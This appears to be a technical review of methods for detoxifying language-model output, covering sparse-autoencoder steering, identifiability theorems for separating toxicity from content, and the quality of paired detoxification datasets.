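To detoxify a model, they subtracted the direction of a toxic feature from the model's activations. Constant steering does this at every token (a word or piece of a word). Per-input steering also does it at every token, but only for inputs in which at least one token activates the feature. Per-token steering does it only at the tokens that activate the feature. They tried each method at five strengths from 0.5 to 2.5, where 1 is the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data.

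The models then continued 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier called Detoxify scored the continuations from 0 to 1. Switching the toxic features off lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 on GPT-2 Small and by 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma. Constant steering lowered it much further, to nearly zero at layer 5 of GPT-2 Small (at strengths 2 and 2.5) and to 0.11 on Gemma (at strength 2.5). Both results beat all five comparison methods, although Goyal, Rathi and colleagues reported constant steering only for the feature that reduced toxicity the most.

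The result for GPT-2 Small is less impressive than it sounds, because incoherent text is rarely toxic. Another language model judged the fluency of 250 continuations and rated nearly all of those from constant steering at strength 1.5 or higher as incoherent. Conditional steering preserved more fluency on GPT-2 Small but removed less toxicity. Gemma mostly stayed as fluent as before, except under per-input steering at layer 20 and strength 2.5. Scores on seven standard benchmarks changed little for either model, and the largest drop was about 6%.

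Fluency and benchmark scores do not measure whether a steered continuation keeps the content of the original. A small test with a chat version of Gemma comes closer to measuring this. The researchers asked the model about toxic language, including the history of a swear word. Under per-token steering, its answers remained informative, but some of the toxic words were censored or garbled. The researchers call this the ideal outcome, but in an answer about the origin of a swear word, the word is part of the content. The features seem to respond to the words themselves, whether or not anyone is using them to insult.

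The size of the dictionary also matters. When they replaced Gemma's dictionary of about 16,000 features with one of about 65,000, steering left toxicity 0.062 higher on average. They attribute this to feature splitting, where one broad feature breaks into several narrow ones. Steering with the sum of the toxic features reduced the gap to 0.01, but someone still had to decide which features to include. Whether toxicity appears as one feature or several therefore depends partly on the dictionary size an engineer chooses.

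### Do two training runs find the same features?

If sparsity were enough to identify the true features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two runs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. The runs shared only 30% of their 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% of about 33,000 on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others, and many of these had convincing descriptions.

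In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. About 52% of the features in a run reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8%. These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the problem is shrinking.

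The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time, because each run produced different axes within it. This is a small example of the rotation problem. If a toxic feature shared such a plane with features for content, the autoencoder could find the plane and still mix toxicity with content.

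In the same study, fewer than 1% of features were unstable in an older autoencoder design that penalises total feature activation, though its reconstructions were less accurate. The GPT-2 dictionary in *Breaking Bad Tokens* uses the same activation function as this design, so its toxic features may be more reproducible than the 30% figure suggests. But a feature that appears in every run can still mix toxicity with content.

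A plausible description of a feature is even weaker evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Most of the stable features disappeared, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. This is a reason to be cautious about *Breaking Bad Tokens*, which used such descriptions to help decide which features counted as toxic.

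### Learning concepts from a model's behaviour

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, call their method unsupervised because it uses a language model's observed behaviour instead of labels for the concepts it looks for. In their main example, a model reads short biographies and answers whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to answer yes for lawyers and no for painters, and for medium-income occupations it answers yes more often for men than for women. This gives four behaviour classes. The method receives the model's activations for each biography and the class of its answer, but not the person's gender or occupation.

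The method relies on two assumptions about the concepts z behind the behaviour. The first is that the probability of class k is proportional to exp(wₖᵀz), where wₖ is a vector of weights for that class. Under this assumption, a network that predicts the classes recovers the concepts up to an affine transformation, which can include a rotation.

The second assumption rules out the rotations. It requires that, for every concept, there are two classes where moving a text from one to the other always requires changing that concept and, for some texts, requires changing nothing else. Gender meets this condition for men and women with medium incomes, and occupation meets it for high and low earners. The method therefore looks for texts from different classes whose learned variables differ in only one coordinate. Under both assumptions, it recovers the concepts up to their order and scale.

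Goyal, Daumé and colleagues tested this on real biographies with simulated answers. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.86 out of 1 for disentanglement, compared with 0.05 without the second assumption. The two most predictive features of a sparse autoencoder reached 0.49 at best. In a case study of refusals, the researchers used phrases such as "I am sorry" to estimate how likely the model was to refuse each prompt, and grouped the prompts into three classes by that likelihood. They interpret the two learned variables as harmfulness and topic, but they had no true values to compare these with, and they describe the assumption as unverifiable in this setting.

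The behaviour classes provide much of the information that labels would otherwise provide. Either an expert defines the classes or an algorithm groups the model's answers, and in both cases every text has a class. Refusals also reflect human judgements of harm, because developers typically use such judgements to teach models what to refuse. If the behaviour were a toxicity classifier's output, the classes would be toxicity labels.

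Two classes, toxic and non-toxic, give only one pair to compare, so the method could identify at most one concept. It is also designed to discard information that does not help predict the behaviour. For example, whether a customer's laptop or phone is broken does not affect a refusal, so the learned variables need not record it. A detoxification system would have to preserve this information, and would need another way to find it.

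## What do toxicity labels guarantee on their own?

If every text in a collection has a correct toxicity label, a system can learn from these labels a variable that determines how toxic its output is. Even then, using that variable to remove toxicity may change the content. In the terms of Shu and colleagues, labels guarantee consistency but not restrictiveness. Real labels add further problems because they contain errors and often correlate with certain topics.

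Labels help only partly in the example of the four complaints about a broken or working computer. Without labels, 24 codes fit the texts equally well. Requiring u to equal the label (1 for rude, 0 for polite) leaves four codes and rules out system B. In two of the four, v records the state of the computer. In the other two, including system A, v has opposite meanings in rude and polite complaints, so changing u to make a complaint polite also changes whether the computer is broken or working.

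### The two theorems

Shu and colleagues consider a model that draws u and v, generates the text h(u, v) and uses u as the label. They require the model to match the data on texts and labels jointly, so that

(h(u, v), u) has the same distribution as (x, t)

They also assume an invertible generator and some continuity conditions. Under these assumptions, their Theorem 1 guarantees that u is consistent with toxicity.

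The proof is short. In the data, the judge's verdict T(x) always equals the label t. Whether verdicts and labels agree depends only on the joint distribution of texts and labels, which the model reproduces. The verdict on a generated text must therefore always equal u:

T(h(u, v)) = u

Since v does not appear on the right-hand side, changing v cannot alter the toxicity. An operator could change the topic of a toxic text and be sure it would stay equally toxic. Detoxification needs the reverse guarantee, that changing u does not change the content.

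Theorem 2 shows that labels are not sufficient to restrict u to toxicity. "Sufficient" here means that some learning algorithm would succeed whatever the true generator was, so an algorithm that succeeds only because its inductive bias suits the data does not count. In the counterexample, the label is an angle and the content is a point on a disc. The model stores the point after rotating the disc by an amount that depends on the label. The rotated disc looks the same as the original, so the model still matches the data, but changing the label while keeping the stored point fixed also changes the content.

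Both theorems also cover comparisons, in which a rater marks only which of two texts is more toxic. Labelling the content as well would guarantee restrictiveness of u, because this is the same property as consistency of v. But these labels would have to cover nearly everything in the text.

### A model that reverses the content

A simpler counterexample needs only one number for the content. Let toxicity t be 0 or 1, and let c be the severity of the fault, which follows the standard normal distribution in toxic and clean complaints alike. A model stores

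z = c if t = 0, and z = −c if t = 1

To write a toxic text, the model reverses the sign again, so it reconstructs every complaint exactly. The bell curve is symmetric, so −c has the same distribution as c. The model therefore also generates new texts and labels with the right frequencies, and z is independent of t.

The trouble starts when an operator sets t to 0 and leaves z as it is:

| Complaint | t | Severity c | Stored z | Severity after setting t to 0 |
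|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, serious fault | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Toxic, serious fault | 1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Toxic, trivial fault | 1 | −1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A fault that was worse than about 90% of the others is now milder than about 90% of them. The consistency average is 0, which is perfect, but if half of the complaints are toxic, the restrictiveness average is 2, the worst possible value.

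The bell curve makes the example easy to calculate, but any continuous distribution would work. The model could store toxic complaints by their reversed percentile, so that the 90th percentile becomes the 10th. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina et al., 2026) calls such a function a measure-preserving automorphism, because it rearranges individual values without changing their overall distribution. The paper shows the effect on images, where several methods that only had to match distributions turned a handwritten 7 into a rotated version of a different digit.

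### Independence does not protect content

Many text style transfer systems, which rewrite a sentence in a different style, use this kind of independence as a training target. In adversarial removal, an encoder turns a sentence into a representation z, and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict the label from z. Engineers train the encoder to make the discriminator fail and train a decoder to rebuild the sentence from z and the label. To change the style, they give the decoder a different label.

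In the sign-flip model, z contains no information about t, so even a perfect discriminator could predict t no better than chance. But switching the label reverses the severity of the fault. A system can therefore fully meet the target of adversarial removal and still damage content.

The target is also hard to reach. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) trained such a model to hide the sentiment of its input, with seven strengths of adversarial penalty. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, the discriminator's accuracy fell from 89% to 52%, close to chance. But a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished representations, recovered the sentiment with at least 85% accuracy at every strength.

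Subramanian and colleagues argue that controlling style does not require independence, and they use back-translation instead. Their model rewrites a sentence with a different label, then learns to recover the original sentence by rewriting the result with the original label. The sign flip would pass this test too, since a severity of 1.3 would become −1.3 after the first rewrite and 1.3 again after the second. As *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) points out, a mapping can be invertible and produce the right distribution without preserving the meaning of any particular input.

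### Two collections of unpaired texts

If one corpus contains toxic comments and another contains clean ones, a comment's corpus can serve as its label in place of a rater's judgment. Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017) studied this setting in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, assuming that both corpora have the same distribution of content. A system can learn the distribution of each corpus, but it has to infer which toxic sentence corresponds to which clean one.

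Shen and colleagues point out that this requires different styles to produce different distributions of text. Otherwise, no one could tell from a corpus which style had produced it. In their first example, the content is a list of independent standard normal numbers, and a style multiplies the list by a matrix A, then adds a constant b and some noise. If b is 0 and A is a rotation or reflection, no method can recover A from the corpus, because of the same symmetry as in the factor analysis example. The sign flip is the one-dimensional case, with A = −1.

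Less regular content can help, but their Lemma 1 is too strong as stated. According to the lemma, different styles of this form always produce different distributions if the content is a mixture of bell curves and at least two of the curves differ in spread. But if half of all faults come from a narrow bell curve and half from a wide one, both centred on 0, the mixture is symmetric, so reversing the sign leaves it unchanged. With a single content number, the result holds if the mixture is lopsided, for example because most faults are minor and a few are very serious. It covers only styles that stretch, shift or mirror the content, though, and a nonlinear model could still reverse the percentiles.

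In the second example, a style is a vocabulary that gives every word of the content a different form. To find the style, we have to match the words of the two corpora by how often they follow one another in each corpus. This search is very hard in general, but it is easier if each word has its own pattern of frequencies. As with the four complaints, uneven frequencies can rule out mixed codes such as system A, but only if rude and polite customers report broken computers equally often.

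Shen and colleagues tested this example by replacing every word in one corpus of reviews with a code word. Their best method, which required the rewritten sentences as a group to match the other corpus, recovered the original text with a BLEU score of 57.4, compared with 97.2 for a translation system trained on paired sentences. Unpaired data can therefore reveal a lot about how sentences correspond, at least when the "style" is a fixed code and the two corpora have the same content.

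They left open when two separate distributions determine how their members correspond. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, give a theorem in which two unpaired domains are enough, even with a nonlinear generator. It assumes that content is independent of style and that the domains vary sufficiently. The second assumption means that for every set of content and style combinations that occurs in all domains and is not defined by content alone, at least two domains contain the set in different proportions.

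A clean corpus and a toxic corpus violate this assumption. The set of clean complaints about faults of above-average severity and toxic complaints about faults of below-average severity contains half of each corpus. The sign-flip model stores exactly these complaints with a positive z.

Letting toxicity vary by degrees does not solve the problem. Suppose toxicity follows bell curves of equal width, centred on 0 in one corpus and on 2 in the other. Texts with a toxicity between 0.5 and 1.5 are then equally common in both, so the assumption fails again. The disc in Shu and colleagues' proof shows why this failure matters. The stored point is independent of the label and has the same distribution in every corpus, however toxic, so more corpora of the same kind would not reveal the error.

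### The reference ambiguity

*Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (Szabó, Hu and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for pictures of cars. The training data are pairs of pictures that show the same type of car from different viewpoints. Since the pairs reveal which pictures share a car type, car type corresponds to toxicity and viewpoint to content.

Suppose there are two types of car and every viewing angle is equally likely. A model can store the angle v for the first type and −v for the second and still reproduce all the pairs. If it then takes the angle from a picture of the first type, seen from 30 degrees to the left, and uses it to draw the second type, it draws that car from 30 degrees to the right. Szabó and colleagues call this the reference ambiguity, because each type of car has its own reference system for angles. By their Proposition 1, it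 can arise whenever two viewpoints are equally likely, even with unlimited data and known distributions.

Toxic and clean texts can likewise have separate reference systems for content. A label identifies which system applies to a text but doesn't connect the two systems. A pair of texts with the same content and different toxicity would connect them at one point.

The ambiguity appeared in only some of the experiments. With cars on a white background, the model transferred the viewpoint correctly in every case that Szabó and colleagues show. When they put photographs behind the same cars, the model got most viewpoints right but some wrong. They suggest that this may be because the pictures were more complex. If so, the ambiguity may also appear in text, which varies in far more ways than pictures of cars on a white background.

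### Why labels often work anyway

Shu and colleagues' experiments suggest that labels often achieve more than the theorems guarantee. They measured consistency and restrictiveness in 864 models trained on Shapes3D, a set of artificial pictures that vary in six factors, such as the colour and size of an object. Each model's supervision targeted only one of the two properties, for a single factor. The correlation between the two properties was "actually quite strong", even though neither implies the other.

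Only 192 of the 864 models used labels. The others learned from comparisons or from various kinds of pairs, so the correlation doesn't measure how often labels succeed. The correlation also doesn't hold in every case. In a separate library of more than 10,000 models, Shu and colleagues found one with a variable that always determined the object's colour, but changing this variable also changed the object's shape.

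The supervision does not guarantee the correlation, so Shu and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias. They do not know why existing models have this bias, and they suspect the correlation has led other researchers to believe labels are enough.

A preference for simple functions is one possible explanation. *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation* (2017) bases its analysis of unpaired images on a version of Occam's razor. The sign-flip model needs an extra rule that reverses z for toxic texts only, and training may tend to avoid such rules. This would help most with swearing and less with contempt, because when the toxicity is swearing, the toxic and clean versions share almost all their words and a network can represent the fault the same way in both.

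### Evidence from text

Studies of text have not repeated this comparison across hundreds of models, and their results are mixed. John (2018), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, reports that style and content "are indeed disentangled in the latent space" of a model, and that the model preserves content better than earlier systems. But in the model that Subramanian and colleagues examined, the sentiment also seemed to be hidden until they trained a new classifier on the model, which detected it.

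Shen and colleagues built a system to reverse the sentiment of sentences from restaurant reviews, then asked people to judge the results. The judges found the intended sentiment in 62.6% of the sentences, but considered only 41.5% to be successful rewrites that kept the content. The system turned "i love the ladies here!" into "i hate the doctor here!", which has the right sentiment but a different target. Such errors show that style can change as intended while content is lost, but a poorly trained model could make them even if the labels were sufficient.

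One of the examples Subramanian and colleagues showcase has the same fault. Their system rewrote a relaxed post about watching *Star Wars* by the Christmas tree as an annoyed post about watching *The Voice* by the computer. They define content as anything that does not depend on the attribute, so if relaxed people write more often about Christmas trees, the tree may not count as content, though someone who wanted only a change of tone would say it does.

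In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure similar properties inside language models, but for facts about cities instead of toxicity. They look for a feature in a model's activations that carries one attribute, such as a city's continent. While the model processes a prompt about Paris, they replace this feature's value with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes as intended, for example by placing Paris in Asia. The Iso score is the share in which other answers stay the same, for example that people in Paris speak French. Cause roughly corresponds to consistency, and Iso to restrictiveness.

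Replacing the whole activation would easily give a high Cause score, but it would also change every other attribute of the city. *MIB* (2025) includes this replacement as a baseline in a test that gives both requirements equal weight, and the baseline fails completely. Huang and colleagues' most effective method therefore trains for both, using the correct answers to questions about the other attributes. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses the same method to isolate the language spoken in a city, with a separate training loss for keeping its continent, country, location and time zone unchanged. Both papers use supervision to protect the other attributes instead of relying on inductive bias. They can do this because a city's attributes can be listed and their correct values looked up, which is much harder for the content of a comment.

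## What do matched sentence pairs and interventions add?

A person can rewrite a toxic comment politely and keep all of its content, even though nobody can list everything in the comment that detoxification should preserve. The original and the rewrite form a matched pair, meaning two texts with the same content, only one of which is toxic. Toxicity labels and matched pairs together are enough to separate toxicity from content if the two texts in each pair really do have the same content, which is doubtful for some of the pairs researchers use.

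### Why labels and pairs are enough together

Shu and colleagues call this kind of supervision match pairing. The person who supplies a pair states only that the two examples share certain factors, not what values those factors take. For example, it is easier to collect pictures of different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses. Similarly, someone can rewrite a warranty complaint without classifying its claims.

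To learn from pairs that share content, a model draws one value of v, then two values u and u′ given that v, and generates a text from each. The generated pairs must match the real ones:

(h(u, v), h(u′, v)) has the same distribution as (g(t, c), g(t′, c))

In every real pair, a perfect judge finds the same content in both texts. Since the model reproduces the distribution of pairs, the judge must also find the same content in both generated texts:

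C(h(u, v)) = C(h(u′, v))

Pairs that share content make v consistent with content. This is the same property as restrictiveness of u, which means that changing u leaves the content alone. Toxicity labels make u consistent with toxicity, as the previous section showed, so a model that matches both the pairs and the labels has a disentangled toxicity variable.

The four complaints about a broken or working computer show what each kind of supervision rules out:

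| Supervision | Codes that fit | Wrong system that survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | A and B |
| Toxicity labels | 4 | A |
| Pairs that share content | 8 | B |
| Labels and pairs | 2 | Neither |

The last two codes differ only in whether v = 1 means broken or working, which does no harm.

Pairs also make it possible to detect the model that reversed the severity of the fault in toxic complaints. With its stored value fixed at 1.3, that model generates a clean complaint about a serious fault and a toxic complaint about a trivial one, and no such pair occurs in the data. One real pair would be enough to reveal this error. A model that scrambled severity in a more complicated way could match a few pairs and still be wrong about others, so the guarantee holds only if the model matches the whole distribution of pairs.

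Detoxification data usually record which text in each pair is toxic, so the pairs are already labeled. A model that reproduces these ordered pairs needs no further supervision if toxicity has only two values. If toxicity varies by degrees, someone still has to rate the texts or compare texts from different pairs.

Shu and colleagues tested such combinations on five image datasets. They used pairs in which only one factor changed, which should give restrictiveness, and pairs that shared only that factor, which should give consistency. Models trained on one kind of pair often did better on the corresponding property, and models trained on both usually achieved both properties. Text is likely to be harder, because these images vary in a few known ways and the researchers could produce perfect pairs at will.

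Human rewrites also make harmless changes in wording, such as replacing "broken" with "not working". Shu and colleagues allow for this by adding a nuisance variable, which covers variation that no one can label or hold fixed. This slightly weakens the guarantee, because changing u may also change the nuisance variable, though it still cannot change the content. Someone has to decide which differences in wording are harmless, and the answer will vary with the task. The difference between "broken" and "not working" matters to a linguist studying how customers describe faults, though not to a repair desk.

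### Finding content when toxicity depends on it

A model that generates every possible pair with the right frequency is hard to train. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved that an encoder, which only turns examples into numbers, can also find the shared content. They based their setup on a common way of training image models, in which a program crops or recolours a picture and the model learns to give both versions similar numbers. They call what the two versions always share "content" and what may change "style". For detoxification, the style variables would be the different aspects of toxicity.

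Their theorem needs these assumptions:

1. The factors are continuous, every combination of them is possible (apart from negligible exceptions), and the generator is smooth and invertible with a smooth inverse.
2. Both members of every pair have exactly the same content.
3. Each style variable changes in some pairs, alone or together with others. When it changes, all values close to the original one are possible.
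4. The number of content variables is known.

Let k be an encoder that gives each text x one number between 0 and 1 per content variable, and let x′ be the other text in its pair. Training minimises

E ‖k(x) − k(x′)‖² − H(k(x))

The first term penalises different codes for the two texts. An encoder could satisfy it by giving all texts the same code, so the second term rewards a high entropy H, which measures how spread out the codes are. Any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum recovers the content up to an invertible function.

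A code that depended on toxicity would differ between the two texts of some pairs, because assumption 3 ensures that every aspect of toxicity changes in at least some of them. The code therefore cannot depend on toxicity, and under that constraint it can be fully spread out only if it keeps all the content.

None of this requires toxicity and content to be independent. People with more serious faults may well write ruder complaints, and the theorem still applies. Von Kügelgen and colleagues checked this on artificial data with five content and five style variables. They trained an encoder on pairs and then tried to predict the true variables from its codes. In the table, 1 is perfect prediction:

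| How the data were generated | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| All style variables change in every pair | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Each style variable changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| The same, with correlations within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| The same, with style also depending on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder found the content in all four cases. Some of the 0.80 for style in the last row is unavoidable because content and style are dependent there. If serious faults make customers rude, anyone who knows how serious a fault is can partly predict how rude the complaint will be. Requiring that the content code not predict toxicity would then mean deleting information about the fault. The 0.37, however, comes from a row where content and style are independent, so a perfect content code could not predict style at all. The trained encoder must have kept some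 style in that row, even though it reached 0.98 for content.

The theorem does not cover recovering style. A system that stores the content correctly in v can still store a mixture of toxicity and content in u, as system B does. Changing u would then leave the content unchanged, but no single value of u would mean "polite" for every text. Fixing this still requires labels.

Detoxification pairs also fit the assumptions poorly. Text consists of discrete words, and the original and its rewrite usually differ a lot in toxicity, but assumption 3 requires that small changes also be possible. For example, rewriters might turn every furious complaint into a curt one and every irritated complaint into a friendly one. A code that groups furious with curt and irritated with friendly would then be the same for both texts in every pair, so an encoder could store it as content. The problem would disappear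 if the tone of the rewrite did not depend on how rude the original was.

Nobody knows how many content variables a comment has. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the encoder too few output dimensions, it learned a mixture of the content variables that left some information out. When they gave it too many, the extra dimensions encoded style. An engineer who guesses the number wrong will therefore either lose content or keep some toxicity.

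### Pairs in which nobody knows what changed

The results so far require knowing which factors a pair shares. Locatello and colleagues dropped this requirement in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020). As von Kügelgen and colleagues describe it, the members of each pair share a random subset of the factors, and the aim is to recover every factor individually. But this approach assumes that the factors are independent and that any of them may change. Complaints violate the independence assumption if the seriousness of a fault affects the customer's tone.

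Interventions can help when factors influence one another. According to *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proved that pairs of observations from before and after an unrecorded random intervention identify every latent variable and the whole causal graph. The proof assumes that the number of variables is known and that each variable is sometimes the intervention's only target. For comments, some pairs would have to change only the dialect, others only the topic, and so on for every aspect of content. Li and colleagues consider these conditions too restrictive for many systems.

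They therefore allow interventions on arbitrary sets of variables. But the data may then identify only an abstraction, a coarser causal model in which several variables can merge into one. This can be harmless for detoxification. If editors always remove swearing and contempt together, a merged variable for both is good enough for a forum that bans both. Merging is a problem if editors always remove contempt together with accusations, because the merged variable would then include the accusations, which readers may need.

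In Li and colleagues' setting, an intervention cuts the target off from its usual causes and then affects everything the target influences. This differs from assuming that content never changes. For example, if anger leads people to exaggerate, a calm customer might have made fewer claims than appear in a polite version of the actual complaint. Only the polite version is a matched pair with the original, because it keeps the same content.

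Li and colleagues also distinguish pairs from separate collections gathered under different conditions. For example, a forum's moderators could compare comments from before and after a rule against insults. They would know which period each comment came from, but not what the same commenter would have written in the other period. Pairs provide that link between individual texts. But methods for separate collections require knowing which condition each text came from, while Li and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing which intervention produced each pair.

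A more modest goal is to recover only the concepts that someone cares about. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran et al., 2024) pursues this goal. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) summarises that paper's method as recovering interpretable concepts through conditioning, which means using data in which a concept is known to take certain values. Recovering the toxicity concept would be enough for a toxicity detector, but a detoxification system also has to write the clean version, and knowing exactly how toxic a text is does not determine what else that version should contain.

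The table compares the main results. All of them assume an invertible generator and enough data to know the relevant distributions:

| Supervision | Further assumptions | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity labels | Correct labels | Consistency of the toxicity variable |
| Pairs that share content | Nothing but toxicity differs | Restrictiveness of the toxicity variable |
| Labels and pairs that share content | Both of the above | Toxicity and content are separated |
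| Pairs that share content, used to train an encoder | Continuous factors, small changes in toxicity possible, known number of content variables | Content is recovered, but toxicity may not be |
| Pairs that share unknown factors | Independent factors, any of which may change | Each factor is recovered |
| Pairs from before and after unknown interventions on single variables | Known number of variables, each sometimes targeted alone | Each variable and the causal graph are recovered |
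| Pairs from before and after unknown interventions on sets of variables | Interventions cut the targets off from their usual causes | A coarser model, in which variables may be merged |

Toxicity labels combined with sentence pairs that share content are the most practical option for detoxification, because nobody has to list the parts of the content or change them one by one.

### Do real detoxification pairs share content?

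The pairs in ParaDetox come from crowd workers, who could skip any sentence they could not rewrite without changing its meaning. This makes the remaining pairs cleaner, but they cover only the texts that workers could detoxify. A guarantee based on these pairs does not extend to threats or to insults that workers skipped.

The three accepted rewrites of the complaint about a broken computer and phone keep different amounts of the writer's exasperation, so a method that learns content from such pairs has to treat exasperation as style. A customer satisfaction survey would need pairs that keep the same level of exasperation, because there it is part of the content.

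Language models can produce pairs much faster. Wang and colleagues built a data set called ParaTox to test a method that alters the parts of a language model responsible for toxic output. They took 6,514 sentences from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about groups of people, and 14,200 from Implicit Hate, which contains harmless posts as well as hateful ones without obvious slurs. For each sentence, they asked the language model Vicuna-13B for a toxic and a non-toxic paraphrase. They chose this model after two Llama models had often refused to write toxic text.

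The prompt for the clean version asks for a polite and completely non-toxic paraphrase without irrelevant content. The prompt for the toxic version explains that a study of offensive language needs examples and asks for a toxic version of the sentence. Wang and colleagues then removed paraphrases that were blank, irrelevant or nonsensical. The share that passed was:

| Source | Toxic paraphrases | Non-toxic paraphrases |
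|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 88.4% | 100% |
| Implicit Hate | 99.57% | 100% |

They attribute the lower figure for ToxiGen to its more explicit and aggressive content, which the model's safety training was more likely to block.

The 100% for clean paraphrases is a concern for anyone who wants matched pairs. Crowd workers produced an acceptable rewrite for only about 60% of the sentences in ParaDetox, where much of the toxicity is swearing that they could delete. Implicit hate should be harder to rewrite, because the hostility is often the main point. A polite paraphrase of the invented sentence "Funny how the thefts started the week they moved in" would either keep the insinuation and still be hateful, or drop it and lose the message. Vicuna's paraphrases may all have been fluent and relevant, but the filter would not catch one that met both criteria and changed the content.

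The toxic paraphrases have the opposite problem. About half of the original sentences were not toxic, so Vicuna had to add toxicity. It could do this with a swear word, but for a neutral sentence about an ethnic group, the obvious way is to add a stereotype or an accusation, which makes a claim that the clean version lacks. Vicuna also wrote both paraphrases in each pair, so each can depart from the original in its own way.

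Wang and colleagues acknowledge that exact counterfactual pairs cannot be observed and that theirs are approximations. They also warn that the pairs depend on Vicuna's abilities and biases and may not capture the variety of human rewrites. ParaTox may still be useful for studying how a language model responds to hateful and harmless statements about the same group, though this is not the same as comparing two texts that differ only in toxicity.

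### When a rewrite drops an accusation

Suppose that a rewriter handles a rude complaint as follows:

| | Text | Rude | Accuses the technician of lying | Concerns the warranty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Your idiot technician lied to me about the warranty. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrite | The information about the warranty was wrong. | No | No | Yes |

The company can no longer tell from this rewrite that a customer has accused one of its employees of lying. A rater could still easily accept it, since it is polite, fluent and about the same problem.

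If many pairs look like this, the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues still holds, but it gives the wrong result for the company. It defines content as whatever the two sentences in a pair always share. They always share the warranty problem but not the accusation, so the accusation becomes part of style, together with the rudeness. If an encoder satisfies the theorem perfectly, its content code will contain no information about the accusation beyond what the warranty problem reveals.

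Now a second customer writes, "Your technician lied to me about the warranty." This is already polite enough to send on, but a system that replaces the whole style part with a typical clean value could still turn it into "The information about the warranty was wrong," removing the accusation as if it were toxic. A toxicity label would show that this message doesn't need to be changed, but it wouldn't stop the system from removing the accusation from the rude version.

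Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the choice of transformation implicitly determines what counts as content and what counts as style. They consider this particularly important in safety-critical uses such as medical imaging. In detoxification, the way people or programs write the sentence pairs determines this split, whether or not anyone intends it.

The theorem also requires content to be the same in every pair, so an accusation that disappears from one pair in a hundred counts as style. In actual training, the encoder would probably still keep a factor that rarely changes, because the penalty for storing it is small and keeping it increases entropy.

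For a model that generates pairs, the effect of bad data is easy to calculate. If the model matches the distribution of the pairs, then it also matches the average difference in content between their two texts:

E ‖C(h(u, v)) − C(h(u′, v))‖² = E ‖C(x) − C(x′)‖²

The left-hand side is the restrictiveness average, which should be 0. The right-hand side is the average difference in content between the two texts of a training pair. Suppose we record an accusation as 1 and its absence as 0. If 20% of the pairs lose an accusation but are otherwise perfect, both sides equal 0.2. A system that has learned these pairs perfectly will lose an accusation in a fifth of its rewrites. Training it on more pairs of the same kind would only make it reproduce this rate more accurately.

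We therefore need to know how often the two texts in an accepted pair differ in content. The pass rates for ParaDetox and ParaTox don't measure this, because they show how many rewrites passed a check, not how many of the original claims were preserved. A data set with a 100% pass rate could have a higher rate of content change than one with a 60% pass rate, and for the reasons above, ParaTox may well be an example.

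Experiments on pictures show that an edit can easily change something it was supposed to leave alone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered scenes with seven classes of object, such as teapots and dragons. They made pairs of pictures either by changing a factor in the rendering program or by editing the finished picture. Editing a complaint is more like editing the finished picture, since nobody has access to a program that generates the complaint.

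When the researchers changed only the colours of the objects, background and lighting in the rendering program, they could predict the object's class perfectly from the learned content. When they instead distorted the colours of the finished picture, the class score fell to 0.42 out of 1, although both pictures in a pair showed the same object. They suggest that the distortion created other features that stayed the same within a pair, and that the encoder stored these instead of the class. Rotating the finished picture also moved the object, so the pairs no longer shared its position. Combining colour distortion with small crops brought the class score back to 1.00. The researchers could find a combination that worked because they knew the true class of every object.

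### Combining imperfect pairs

Two collections of pairs with different faults can sometimes preserve all the content between them, even if no single collection does. For example, human rewriters might sometimes drop accusations but always keep the writer's dialect, while a language model told to keep every accusation might turn dialect into standard English. A system trained on either collection alone would learn to change something besides toxicity.

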